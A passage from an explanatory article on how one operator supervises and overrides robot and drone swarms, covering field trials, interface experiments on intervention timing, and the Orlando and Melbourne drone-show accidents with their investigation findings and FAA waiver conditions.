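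Blocked vehicles were another cause. On the visitors' day, the commander did not wait as usual for the vehicles to resolve the blockages themselves, and began creating tactics to clear the launch area within minutes. The study's highest score, 70.23, came at 10:07, when the commander was trying to work out which drones were still blocked and whether returning drones had finished their tasks or been neutralised. Each vehicle's symbol showed its state, but with dozens of vehicles in the air, a list of returning vehicles and their reasons for returning would probably have been quicker to read.

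Network problems caused some of the worst periods. At one point, the position data were at least half a minute out of date, so a drone flying at 5 m/s could be 150 m from where the display showed it. "We were flying blind," one commander said. The study's longest overload came on 17 November, while the commander was trying to issue tactics through a system that kept failing. The team had just restarted the system with only 30 simulated vehicles.

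Conversation also added to the commanders' workload, because they had to answer colleagues' questions and take new instructions while keeping track of the swarm. One mentioned a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new tasks. On 18 November, when both commanded the swarm and each was responsible for half of their area, one felt that the workload had fallen, but the other felt that it had risen because they had to warn each other about possible conflicts and work out whose orders had caused what.

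### The falling drones of 17 November

The clearest failure of an override came later in the same shift on 17 November, when the wind was gusting at 28 mph (45 km/h), stronger than the team had ever flown in. At 13:31, the commander started the mission plan, but the headset received no position data from the vehicles. Almost immediately, drones of an older model, the 3DR Solo, began to fall. Adams and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the wind tilted the drones beyond their set limits and they stopped correcting.

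Colleagues asked the commander to bring the drones back, but the commander could not issue the order without the data. The commander fixed the connection after about four minutes and began sending the Solos back at 13:37, six minutes after the launch.

People noticed the problem quickly and agreed on the right override, but the interface failed because it depended on the same network as everything else. A separate radio channel with a single "all land" command might have saved some of the drones still flying. It could not have helped those already falling, which needed either a better onboard controller or a rule against launching in such wind.

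A smaller first launch would also have limited the damage. The team had flown two drones as a test about an hour earlier, but had then restarted the system several times. If the team had checked that position data were arriving from two drones before launching the rest, it would have found the fault in a few minutes, while the override was still easy.

### What two expert commanders can show

Adams and colleagues provide good evidence that one person can command a large swarm, since even one case proves it is possible. Their evidence comes from outdoor missions with real robots, where they faced bad weather and unreliable equipment. Laboratory experiments usually leave out such problems. They also recorded in detail what the commanders were doing when their workload rose, which is useful to designers whether or not other people would reach the same scores.

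But both commanders had helped develop the system over four years on the project, and they used the interface for three to eight hours a week. When something broke, they could sometimes repair it during the mission, as one did with the connection on 17 November. An ordinary soldier would probably have had to call for help, and the study cannot show how many robots such a person could command.

The effect of the commander also cannot be separated from the effect of the shift. One commander was in overload 4.8 per cent of the time and the other 1.7 per cent. The first may have been more easily overloaded, or may just have been on duty for both the visitors' day and the many technical faults the day after.

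The workload scores are uncertain. The headset left no room for the team's eye tracker, so the researchers took a fixed value for visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. They had trained the rest of the algorithm on that task too. The fixed value could not rise when a hundred symbols started moving, so the scores may be too low at the busiest moments. They may also be too high at times, because stress raises the heart rate and the algorithm sometimes misclassified this as physical effort. The commander on the visitors' day rated their stress at the maximum shortly before the start, so some of that day's overload may have been nerves. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings.

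The figure of "a hundred robots" also needs qualification. On the visitors' day, the commander launched 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, but not all at once, and enemy tags soon neutralised many of them. Simulated vehicles brought the total to 103. On 17 November, one person had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at the same time, and the workload stayed mostly normal. However, all of those vehicles were simulated, and simulated vehicles never blocked one another.

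One commander gave the swarm its orders, but a large crew ran the dispatcher, changed batteries, revived neutralised drones and watched for danger. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much labour a swarm would save.

Finally, the researchers measured workload but did not test overrides, such as how quickly a commander would notice one drone heading for a person or how often the commander would stop the wrong vehicle. A commander with a normal workload may still miss the drone while watching the other end of the town.

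### From piloting to giving orders

Military operators have since begun to work in a similar way outside exercises. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system that delivers supplies at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system plans routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The drones take off one after another and fly there without GPS, which the enemy can jam. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies them by hand only in the last minutes of the mission.

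This planned takeover avoids many of the difficulties car drivers face, because the operator knows roughly when it will come and can look at the drone's surroundings beforehand. But the operator can fly only one drone at a time by hand, so the fan-out limit applies again at the end of the flight. Launching the drones one after another helps only if the gaps are long enough. If the final stage took three minutes, drones arriving one minute apart would soon have to wait for the operator.

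The ministry reports that the Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but does not say how many drones each operator controlled or how many the battalion lost. Some of the increase may have come from more drones or better weather.

The US military wants to reduce the operator's manual work further. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into actions by a fleet of unmanned vehicles (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, one of the officers behind the challenge, said commanders should be able to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want without clicking through menus.

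Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes some of the commands that the software has to understand, including one that tells the vehicles to hold their position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a certain line. Because this sort of order contains its own exception, the commander in effect makes part of the override decision in advance, and the vehicles can respond even if jamming has cut them off from the commander.

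Spoken commands in plain language could remove some of the work that overloaded the CCAST commanders. Saying "Send back all the older drones" is much quicker than selecting each one. But the software may misunderstand which drones the commander means, and a voice command may fail in a noisy place. An emergency stop should therefore not depend on speech alone, and ISO's single-action rule makes as much sense for a swarm as for a factory robot.

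The Pentagon also instructs companies to prevent "false assumptions of control" when connections break. The software must show operators realistically whether they can reach the vehicles and what the vehicles will do by themselves. The CCAST display already showed the state of the data links. A more useful display would also show what each vehicle will do if its link stays down, since that determines whether the commander has to worry about the vehicle.

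An operator who gives an order to a group of robots can have very little time to reverse it. Breaking Defense describes a separate US experiment in January 2026 in which a person chose the targets and four drones carried out the attack. One drone led the other three, which struck three mock tanks within seconds of one another, so the operator's main chance to prevent a mistake was before giving the order.

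Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carried a Pentagon statement on 19 November that the Orchestrator programme had moved forward. The Pentagon said it would publish the results when the challenge ends. No public evidence yet shows how well operators can correct or stop a fleet with the software.

Civilian researchers are working on the same change of role. In *HECTOR*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a fleet of 80 robots whose operator could add a mission, cancel one, change its priority or deadline, or assign particular robots to it. The software then reorganised the fleet's work, and the operator could also approve the teams it proposed. These commands suit changes of plan, and cancelling an outdated mission need not disturb the others. They are less suited to emergencies, where the operator may need to stop a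 robot before thinking about which mission it belongs to.

### Novice and expert supervisors

According to Breaking Defense, the Orchestrator should let ordinary service members command a group of vehicles without special training. Plain language may make orders easier to give, but the operator still has to judge whether an order is needed.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested this judgement with 27 people in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. Each person watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems and could help it once in each by setting a point for it to drive to. The robot eventually ran into trouble, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they stepped in. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnels the robot explored with that help.

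The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. The five experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover and chose better points, which led it away from the trouble. With help from novices, the robot did not explore a significantly larger area than it did alone, but it did better with help from intermediate or experienced operators. Novices were still about as confident (7.0 out of 10) as experienced operators (6.8), while the intermediate group was much less confident (4.2). Only 19 of the 27 people gave ratings.

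Five experienced operators are too few to represent experts in general. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four runs as coming from different people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The only risk was wasted time. If the robot had been about to hit someone, the novices' habit of stepping in early would have been better. Training therefore has to teach people which problems can wait, as well as how to use the controls.

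Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. With a hundred robots, such requests could save the operator from watching every robot, though they may also arrive faster than one person can answer them. But a robot can ask for help only if it detects that it has a problem. In one of the four tunnel systems, the study's robot never got stuck, but near the end it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and on average the robot explored more of that system alone than with human help.

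## When to intervene in a swarm

The experienced operators in the tunnel experiment did better partly because they gave the robot time to free itself. A swarm operator has another reason to wait, since the robots may still be adjusting to the previous command and a new one can undo their progress.

At Fort Campbell, a central program gave each vehicle its instructions, but Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, reserve the word "swarm" for robots that coordinate through local rules, each reacting only to its own state and whatever is nearby. In one well-known set of rules, based on animal groups, a robot moves away from neighbours that are too close, lines up with those at a middle distance and approaches those farther off. The resulting flock keeps working when a few robots fail, but the operator can influence its overall behaviour only indirectly.

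### How a swarm settles on a direction

Suppose an operator sends a swarm a new heading, and each robot misreads it slightly because its estimate of direction is off. To correct this, each robot can replace its heading every two seconds with the average of its own and those of the neighbours it can detect. In this example, three robots are in a row, and the two at the ends cannot detect each other.

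| Time | Left robot | Middle robot | Right robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0° | 30° | 90° |
| 2 s | 15° | 40° | 60° |
| 4 s | 27.5° | 38.3° | 50° |
| 6 s | 32.9° | 38.6° | 44.2° |

The robots end up at about 38.6°, slightly below the true average of 40°, because the middle robot influences both others. If all three could detect one another, they would all turn to 40° at the first update, so a well-connected swarm settles faster.

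An operator who sends one correction after another can split a swarm that would have agreed on a direction without help. Each new heading brings the errors back, and the robots move apart while they start averaging again. If two neighbours drive off at right angles at 0.5 m/s and can detect each other only within 4 m, they lose contact in less than six seconds. Each part of the swarm then settles on its own direction, and the parts keep separating.

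### Steering with a 20-second delay

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) used this speed, sensor range and averaging rule in an experiment with 21 people. Each person steered 40 simulated robots around a 100 m by 100 m field with 40 hidden targets, using a worksheet that showed roughly how many targets each region contained. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found little. The robots' errors were so large that about half the robots would have set off more than 45° from the intended heading.

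Participants could stop the robots, give them a heading, or make them keep between 1.5 and 3 m from their nearest neighbours. The spacing command held the swarm together and spread it out evenly. But the robots estimated their neighbours' headings from their movements, so adjusting their spacing made the averaging less accurate, and participants had to decide when to use the command.

Each participant did the task under three conditions, in random order and on different maps. One condition had no delay. Another had a link delay of 10 s in each direction, so participants saw the first effect of a command 20 s after giving it. The third had the same delay and a predictive display, which drew a lighter shadow ahead of each robot to show where it would be when a new command reached it.

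| Average | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Target-rich area covered | 1.47 m²/s | 0.98 m²/s | 1.24 m²/s |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

(The figure 18.86 appears twice in the last column, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

The connectivity score is calculated from the network of robots that can detect one another. It is zero if the swarm is in separate pieces. For 40 robots, it would be about 0.006 in a single chain and 40 if all could detect one another. All three averages therefore indicate loosely connected swarms, but connectivity was about a third higher with the delay than without it.

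The delay lowered participants' target count by about a sixth because they steered by outdated positions, which left the swarm in the wrong place more often. The swarm on the screen was 5 m behind the real one, which moved another 5 m before a command arrived. Someone who turned the swarm just as it appeared to reach a good area turned it 10 m too late. But participants also tended to wait for the result of one command before giving the next, so they gave fewer commands. The swarm became more cohesive because it had longer to settle after each one.

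The predictive display dealt with the second problem and kept the first benefit. Walker and colleagues conclude that it removed the harm from the delay, since scores with prediction did not differ significantly from scores without delay. That conclusion is a little too strong for an experiment with 21 people. Based on the average scores, the display recovered about two thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage.

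Walker and colleagues take the connectivity figures as evidence of neglect benevolence, in which some swarms do better if the operator waits before giving the next command. This evidence is indirect, because the delay changed what participants knew as well as how long they waited. Kolling and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later summarised the experiment as showing that people who gave frequent commands performed worse. The swarm did hold together less well under frequent commands, but participants found the most targets in the condition where they gave the most commands.

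In the experiment, more than one way of timing the spacing command also worked well. People who used it after most of their headings had better-connected swarms and covered more ground, but their swarms strayed further from the intended direction. For those who used it least, the robots reached agreement on more headings. Both groups found about as many targets. With the delay, participants usually gave the spacing command before they could see the heading's effect.

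### The best moment for a redirect

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues formally defined neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), and their coauthor Sycara explained the definition in a lecture, *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2016). The definition uses a description of how the swarm moves by itself, one human command, a goal, and a measure of performance, such as the time taken to reach the goal. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state leads to worse performance than giving it later. A swarm exhibits neglect benevolence if it has any such states.

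When the measure is time, let T(x) be the time the swarm needs to reach the goal if the command arrives in state x, and let x(t) be the state after t seconds without a command. The starting state x(0) is neglect benevolent if, for some wait t,

t + T(x(t)) < T(x(0))

A single robot is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose its speed in metres per second is always a tenth of the remaining distance in metres, so it slows down as it approaches its goal. It starts 10 m from its original goal, but the operator now wants it to stop 2 m short of that point. It counts as having arrived once it is within 10 cm of the new goal.

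| Command given after | Robot settles at new goal after |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 43.8 s |
| 10 s | 38.2 s |
| 16.1 s | 16.1 s |
| 20 s | 38.7 s |
| 30 s | 57.1 s |

If the operator gives the command immediately, the robot starts slowing down for the new, nearer goal and creeps over the last stretch. If the operator waits, the robot keeps its speed toward the farther goal and reaches the new one on the way. After 16.1 s it has passed the new goal and must come back. The robot is in place within 30 s only if the operator gives the command between about 14 and 18 s after the start. Sycara likewise mentions deadlines that a swarm can meet only if the operator delays the command.

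A real swarm seldom passes exactly through the formation the operator wants, so the best moment to intervene is usually when it comes closest to that formation. In one of Sycara's examples, a command to robots in a room was too early at 10.0 s, and the best time was 20.6 s. In another, the swarm split when the operator sent the command immediately, and only four robots reached the goal. All of them reached it when the command was delayed. Thome (2014) demonstrated the effect on small wheeled robots that changed from a square to a line, in a student poster with the same title as Nagavalli and colleagues' paper.

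According to Sycara, the researchers proved that all stable linear time-invariant systems exhibit neglect benevolence. Linear time-invariant systems follow fixed rules and respond in proportion to their inputs. Averaging among robots that never lose contact fits this description. The proof does not cover the swarm in Walker and colleagues' experiment, because its members drift in and out of range.

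The proof also does not establish that people can find the right moment. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a swarm that was moving into one formation when the operator wanted another. Participants chose when to give the command, and the researchers compared their timing with the calculated optimum. Participants learned to approximate the optimum during the experiment, and they did better when the display showed the quantities on which the robots were converging.

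The display probably helped because a change of formation is hard to recognise. People readily see dots that move together as a group, but robots changing from a circle to an S all move in different directions. *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) found that people recognised robots gathering at a point more easily than robots flocking or dispersing. Participants in the timing experiment also had repeated practice at one kind of task, unlike an operator who has to redirect an unfamiliar swarm once, in an emergency.

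### Why a stop cannot wait

All these experiments measured how well or how quickly a swarm did its task. If a person is standing in the swarm's path, the time to the next formation hardly matters, and each second of waiting brings the robots closer. Waiting is useful for a change of direction because the robots have to agree on the new one. But each robot can switch off its motors by itself, so a stop works equally well halfway through a turn. This applies to robots on the ground, not to drones in flight.

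Designers should therefore keep the stop and redirect commands separate. Software should never delay a stop, but it may reasonably advise an operator to delay a redirect, or hold the redirect until a better moment, as long as the screen shows that it is doing so. Otherwise the operator may think the command has failed and send it again.

Stopping a swarm has drawbacks even when the robots are on the ground. In Walker and colleagues' simulation, robots could judge their neighbours' headings only from their movement, so a swarm would not have settled on a heading while stopped. To restart it, the operator would have had to send a new heading, which would have introduced new errors. These drawbacks matter little if someone is in danger, but they make stopping a poor way to gain time for an ordinary change of plan.

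A stop command also has to spread through the swarm quickly. Sycara compares two ways of passing on a leader's instruction. In "flooding", robots recognise the leader's command and relay it. In "consensus", the leader only influences the averages its neighbours compute. In Sycara's illustration, flooding took 20 rounds of communication, compared with 4,000 for consensus. Consensus coped better with sensor errors, so it may suit gradual steering, but an emergency stop needs something like flooding. With Walker and colleagues' delay, even an instantly relayed command would have come too late to protect a person who appeared on the screen 8 m ahead of the robots. Only the robots' own sensors could have stopped the robots in time.

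The hardest cases are those where the swarm is in danger and redirecting it might save it. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019) argue in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* that designers should limit how strongly a swarm responds to its operator. They simulated robots that searched for the best site the way honeybees look for a nest, with an operator who could place beacons to attract them. A weak beacon attracted most of the exploring robots that came near it, while a strong one also sent out robots waiting at the base and made them ignore sites elsewhere.

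In one simulation, the operator knew of an excellent site but not of the traps around it. The swarm lost at most 21 per cent of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80 per cent with strong ones. Weak influence protected the swarm from an ill-informed redirect, but it would have blocked a well-informed one just as effectively. Every robot must obey a stop, so limits on the operator's influence should apply to commands that attract or steer, not to stop commands.

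### Predictions and timing aids

Operators could time redirects better if they could see what a command would do. The display in Walker and colleagues' experiment compensated for delay, as did the predictor Verplank proposed for submersibles, but it only extended each robot's current path in a straight line at constant speed. It showed where the robots would be when the command arrived, not how they would respond to it. It was least reliable just after a new heading, when the robots were still turning and the swarm was most likely to split.

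Nagavalli and colleagues' 2014 algorithm calculates the best time for a command. *On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (Nagavalli, Chakraborty and Sycara, 2017) extends this work to a series of goals, with an algorithm that chooses the order of the goals and how long each behaviour should last. Such aids need an accurate model of the swarm, and they need information about what the operator wants before the operator gives a command.

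*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests that software could estimate a swarm's readiness for a command from the time since the last command, how well the robots are holding together and how accurately they are following their heading. An interface could show this estimate as a "settling" or "settled" light. The estimate would be less precise than calculating the swarm's response at each possible time and choosing the best one, but it would depend less on a perfect model.

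A light that signals when to intervene should not be designed on the assumption that more contact between robots is always better. *Excess of Social Behavior Reduces the Capacity to Respond to Perturbations* (2015) found that, in a standard model of collective motion, a swarm responds less to local disturbances once interaction passes a certain level. If one robot reacts to an obstacle, the others may not respond if they give too much weight to the group's average motion.

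### What to put on the screen

An operator may not need to see every robot to predict what a swarm will do. In *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (2016), Walker, Lewis and Sycara asked people to make such predictions using four kinds of display. People predicted as accurately from a centre point with an ellipse around the swarm as they did when they could see every robot. They did worse with displays that showed only a few "leader" robots. The ellipse display also needs much less data, which helps on a slow link. But an ellipse can hide a robot that has stopped or a gap opening in the middle, so an operator who may have to intervene also needs a warning about these.

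*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) describes a tablet display that lets an operator intervene when a swarm meets hazards. Thirty-one people used it to supervise 20 simulated robots searching for a target among hazards that could disable them. The display showed active robots in dark blue, trapped ones in yellow and disabled ones in light blue. Messages gave the map coordinates of each hazard, and participants tapped those squares to make the robots avoid them. They could also swipe to push all the robots near their finger for a few seconds, which freed trapped ones. The designers left out commands to single robots because it is hard to tap one robot in a crowd.

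Marking a square redirects the robots gently, because it changes their surroundings but not their search rules. In nearly 94 per cent of the tasks, participants kept more than half the robots active, and in nearly 67 per cent more than half reached the target. The study did not compare the display with another, so these results show that the interface was usable but not that its design principles were the reason. The tablet also showed participants where the hazards were, but in practice noticing a hazard may take up much of the time.

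Operators' mental load still rises with fleet size even when they have a better overview. *FleetScape* (2026) tested a mixed-reality sand table for drone fleets of three sizes. Participants relied on it as their main display, yet their ratings of mental load rose from 4.17 to 5.83 and then 6.33 as the fleet grew.

Giving up local control could avoid many of these difficulties. *Centralized Control Architecture for Human-Supervised Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* recommends central control for critical missions, with backup command posts, on the grounds that decentralised swarms limit human oversight. A central planner can work out the consequences of a redirect before sending it. But the drones at Fort Campbell fell when the central system lost contact with them, and backup posts help only if the robots can still reach one.

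### Herding a swarm

Some swarms, such as a flock of birds on an airport runway, don't take commands and can only be influenced from outside. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) studied this problem in virtual reality in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, using a robot "sheepdog" and 25 simulated animals that moved away from it. Twenty-four people had 90 seconds per trial to drive as many animals as possible into a pen.

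In one condition, participants steered the sheepdog continuously with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for four commands: circle left, circle right, drive and stop. The computer drew the smallest outline without dents that enclosed the whole flock, and used the outline's centre and widest extent to choose the sheepdog's path. For "drive", it placed the sheepdog beyond the outline on the side opposite the pen. It updated this position as the flock moved, so the command worked the same way when the flock changed shape.

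Participants penned an average of 20 animals with the commands and 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the commands, at 9.66 against 11.87 on a 21-point scale. Both methods worked less well when the animals were less likely to stay together. Yadav and colleagues had expected the commands to help most with these looser flocks, but the difference between the methods did not depend significantly on the type of flock.

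The software already had the pen's location, so the commands automated much of the planning as well as the steering. The commands would have been less useful if the goal had changed halfway through. The simulation also had no obstacles or delay, and the computer could always detect every animal.

Loose flocks sometimes split, and even one stray animal could shift the calculated centre, so the researchers made the software ignore groups of fewer than three. This kept the sheepdog behind the main flock but also stopped it from fetching the strays. The "stop" command halted the sheepdog, but animals close to it could go on moving away. The sheepdog would have had to back off to relieve the pressure on them completely.

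Although the commands doubled the average score, 10 of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, and one said they liked having control at all times. Fourteen participants suggested combining the two methods, using the commands most of the time but steering the sheepdog directly if the flock split or scattered. One of the others wanted a button to adjust how tightly the sheepdog circled, and another wanted more sheepdogs to round up separate groups.

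Yadav and colleagues recommend such a direct override but did not test it. A person could plausibly take over a single sheepdog, but not 40 robots at once. Judging by the joystick scores, though, people would often herd worse by hand than the software does. Like the operators in Bainbridge's plants, they would also usually take over when the job is hardest. The interface would also have to show clearly who is steering.

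## The Orlando drone show of 2024

On 21 December 2024, drones collided during a holiday light show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

One pilot was in charge of 500 drones. In a typical show, each drone follows its own list of timed positions and does not react to its neighbours, so the drones only look like a swarm. They avoid collisions only if every drone is in the right place at the right time.

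The NTSB, which also investigated the Tempe crash, described the events in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. Its final report followed in 2026, and WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a story from a local radio station, covers the findings. Together they give this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 days before | The operator, Sky Elements, cuts its standard boundary margin from 5 m to 1 m, but the pilot does not update the laptop |
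| Setting up | The software has the show's centre about 5 m from where it should be and its heading turned by about 7° |
| Before the show | About five drones do not accept the launch data, and the crew works on the Wi-Fi |
| About 5 minutes before | All 500 drones are on the network; the crew restarts the fleet and removes two drones that are still not ready |
| About 6:30 p.m. | The drones take off in uneven layers |
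| Moving to the first picture | Drones collide and fall, and one streaks towards the audience |
| Rest of the show | The remaining drones finish the programme and land |

Sky Elements recovered about 42 of the affected drones, the police recovered one, and about five probably fell into the lake. That makes roughly 48, about a tenth of those that took off. The nearest weather station recorded a clear sky and a wind of 6 knots (3 m/s).

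The two accounts differ on what the drones had received. The NTSB wrote in its preliminary report that nobody had sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths. WDBO reports that 498 of the 500 drones got the update when the crew adjusted the show's centre. Neither account establishes whether the other two were the drones the crew removed, which stayed on the ground and could not have hit anything.

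### What the pilot saw and did

The easiest way to override the show was not to launch it. But after the restart, the systems on all the remaining drones showed green, which confirmed that the drones were ready to fly but not that the show was in the right place. Because the show's centre was wrong, the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the launch site, and that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the settings. Software could probably have caught the error by comparing the drones' reported positions on the ground with their planned ones, and blocking the countdown if they were 5 m apart.

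The uneven layers at take-off were the last warning before the collisions. The NTSB did not state in its preliminary report who noticed them, how high the drones were or how many seconds were left, so nobody can work out from it how much time there was to intervene. Once a drone was falling, it was too late for any command, since a fall from 30 m takes about 2.5 s.

After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones by eye and on the ground station's display. He considered pausing the show but decided it was safer to continue, because of the steps involved in pausing, the need to recover drones in mid-air, and their flight paths. The preliminary report does not describe those steps or list the pilot's other commands, so it is unclear whether he could have landed one group of drones or cut the motors of a single one.

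The pilot's decision to continue the show was reasonable given those difficulties. The programme already contained a route to the ground for every drone, and a pause could have disrupted the timing that kept them apart. No more drones were lost, but the heading was still wrong, so the remaining drones flew the rest of the show closer to the spectators than planned. The pilot probably did not know this, since the operator reported the 7° error after reviewing the drones' logs. A safe landing under those conditions is weak evidence that continuing was the best choice.

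Sky Elements has since allowed more time for setup, required a chief pilot or second-in-command to verify the preparations, and expanded pilot training. These measures make a bad launch less likely, but none makes it quicker to pause a show.

### Four ways to stop drones in the air

A pilot can tell drones to hold their position, land where they are, return to the launch site (strictly speaking, a redirect) or cut their motors. Each command can cause harm in some circumstances.

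| Command | Drones close together | People below | No radio contact | Best used on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Works if every drone can stay still | Drones remain overhead | Gains time, but nobody can send the next command | All drones, or a whole group |
| Land in place | A drone may come down on one below | Drones land on people, though slowly | A drone can do it alone | All drones, if the ground is clear |
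| Return | Paths may cross | Drones leave, but may pass over more people | A drone can do it alone if it knows its position | One drone, or small groups in turn |
| Cut motors | A drone may hit others as it falls | Drones fall on people at speed | Needs a rule stored on board | One drone, as a last resort |

An accident in Melbourne on 14 July 2023 shows how several of these commands work in practice. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) gives the times to the second, using a recording of the pilot's screen. The pilot launched 500 drones in wind stronger than they could handle. The pilot did not know that the ground station displayed the wind speed, and the software gave no alarm.

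Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 drones were reporting errors. The swarm stayed above the launch site for about another half-minute, then automatically set off for the show area over the harbour. About a minute after the first errors, the pilot first tried to make the drones hold position. The command failed because he had not selected any drones. He tried again five seconds later, and the second command reached all the drones that were still connected.

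A pilot should be able to order an emergency hold without first selecting any drones. If none are selected, the safest assumption is usually that the hold applies to every drone. Cutting the motors should require the pilot to choose a drone, because applying that command to every drone by default would be dangerous.

Even the successful hold did not save the Melbourne drones, because the wind was too strong for them to hold their position. The drones flew as little as 1.5 m apart during the show and had no sensors for avoiding one another. Less than a minute after the command, the ground station lost contact with almost 400 of them within 20 seconds. Some were holding, others were trying to return, and others were landing in place, in the water. In all, 427 drones were lost.

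The pilot also tried to send the worst-affected drones home one at a time. At an assumed 5 s each, sending 400 drones home this way would have taken 33 minutes, longer than the 26 minutes this model can hover on a full battery. Individual commands are better suited to a single stray drone. When one flew away, the pilot had the copilot switch off its motors. Switching off the motors can be the right choice even near a crowd, if the drone is heading towards people but still above empty ground.

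Sending every drone home at once is quicker but may create new collisions, because the drones start from positions the show's designers did not plan for. Drones may also all return at once without a command if they lose their control links. In Pilot Institute's *Sample Part 107.35 Drone Waiver*, a training company's model application to fly several drones, each drone returns to its take-off point if its link fails. This is a sensible version of stopping on loss of signal for one drone, but 400 drones that lose their links together need return routes that do not cross, or different heights and departure times.

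For a show like Orlando's, the best moment to stop is while the drones are still above the launch grid, where there should be no spectators. The drones could hold there and then land one layer at a time, starting with the lowest. In Melbourne, the software moved the swarm on unless the pilot intervened within about half a minute. It would have been safer to require his consent, or to block the move automatically while dozens of drones were out of position. The Melbourne operator has since added several points in the launch sequence at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

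Such losses have continued. The ATSB (2026) is investigating a show at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026 in which 89 drones were lost when they hit the water or the ground. Nobody was hurt.

### Why the geofence gave too little protection

A geofence is a boundary stored in a drone's software. When the drone crosses the boundary, it automatically carries out a set response, so a geofence can stop it without a radio link or an alert pilot. Drone shows often use two geofences. Crossing the inner, "soft" fence makes the drone return or land, and crossing the outer, "hard" fence cuts its motors.

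A drone that cuts its motors at the hard fence keeps moving forward as it falls. At 5 m/s and a height of 50 m, it takes about 3.2 s to reach the ground and travels another 16 m horizontally, ignoring air resistance. A tailwind carries it farther. The audience therefore has to be farther beyond the fence than the drone can travel, just as a worker has to stay clear of a robot arm until it stops.

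In Orlando, two errors reduced the distance between the fence and the audience. One was a margin of 5 m instead of the company's standard 1 m. The margin apparently determined how far a drone could stray beyond the planned show before triggering the fence, so the larger margin would have put the fence 4 m closer to the audience.

The wrong heading mattered more. Turning a show by 7° moves a point 150 m from the pivot by about 18 m, and WDBO reports that the error brought the show about 18 m nearer the spectators. The fence turned with the show, so if the two errors added up, it was about 22 m too close, more than the 16 m that the drone in the example needs to fall.

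The fence could not catch the heading error because its position depended on the same heading, so a drone that was off course still registered as inside the permitted area. A second fence, drawn from the surveyed position of the crowd barrier and stored separately from the show, would not have moved. Software could have compared the planned flight paths with that fence before take-off and blocked the launch if any path came too close to it.

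The NTSB did not state in its preliminary report whether the drone that hit the boy crossed the fence or whether its motors were still running. A correctly placed fence might have made the drone fall short of the audience. But a drone damaged in a collision may be unable to respond to its fence, in which case only distance protects the people below.

### US rules on one pilot with many drones

Under Part 107, the main US rules for small drones, a person needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to pilot more than one drone at a time. The FAA suspended Sky Elements' waiver after the accident, according to DroneDJ's *Misaligned drones, tech failures* (2025). By the following summer it had issued another, *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2025-01609* (2025), valid for six days in July.

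A more recent waiver for the company shows what the FAA now asks for. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) allowed one pilot to fly up to 18,825 drones at a site in Texas in September and October 2026. These are conditions for one operator at one site, not general rules, but several of them address what went wrong in Orlando:

- **Preparation:** A second certified pilot must agree to the final plan and sign the checklist, although for some drones a "virtual co-pilot" process can replace this person. Any change that could affect the flight area or the fences requires a new checklist.
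- **Observers:** The crew needs one observer for every 500 drones, which makes 38 for the largest permitted show.
- **Alerts and commands:** The ground station must alert the pilot when a drone leaves its fence or loses its link, and the emergency commands must be available throughout the flight.
- **Distance:** The operator must calculate how far a drone could travel after its motors stop at the hard fence, add a safety factor, and keep spectators out of that area.

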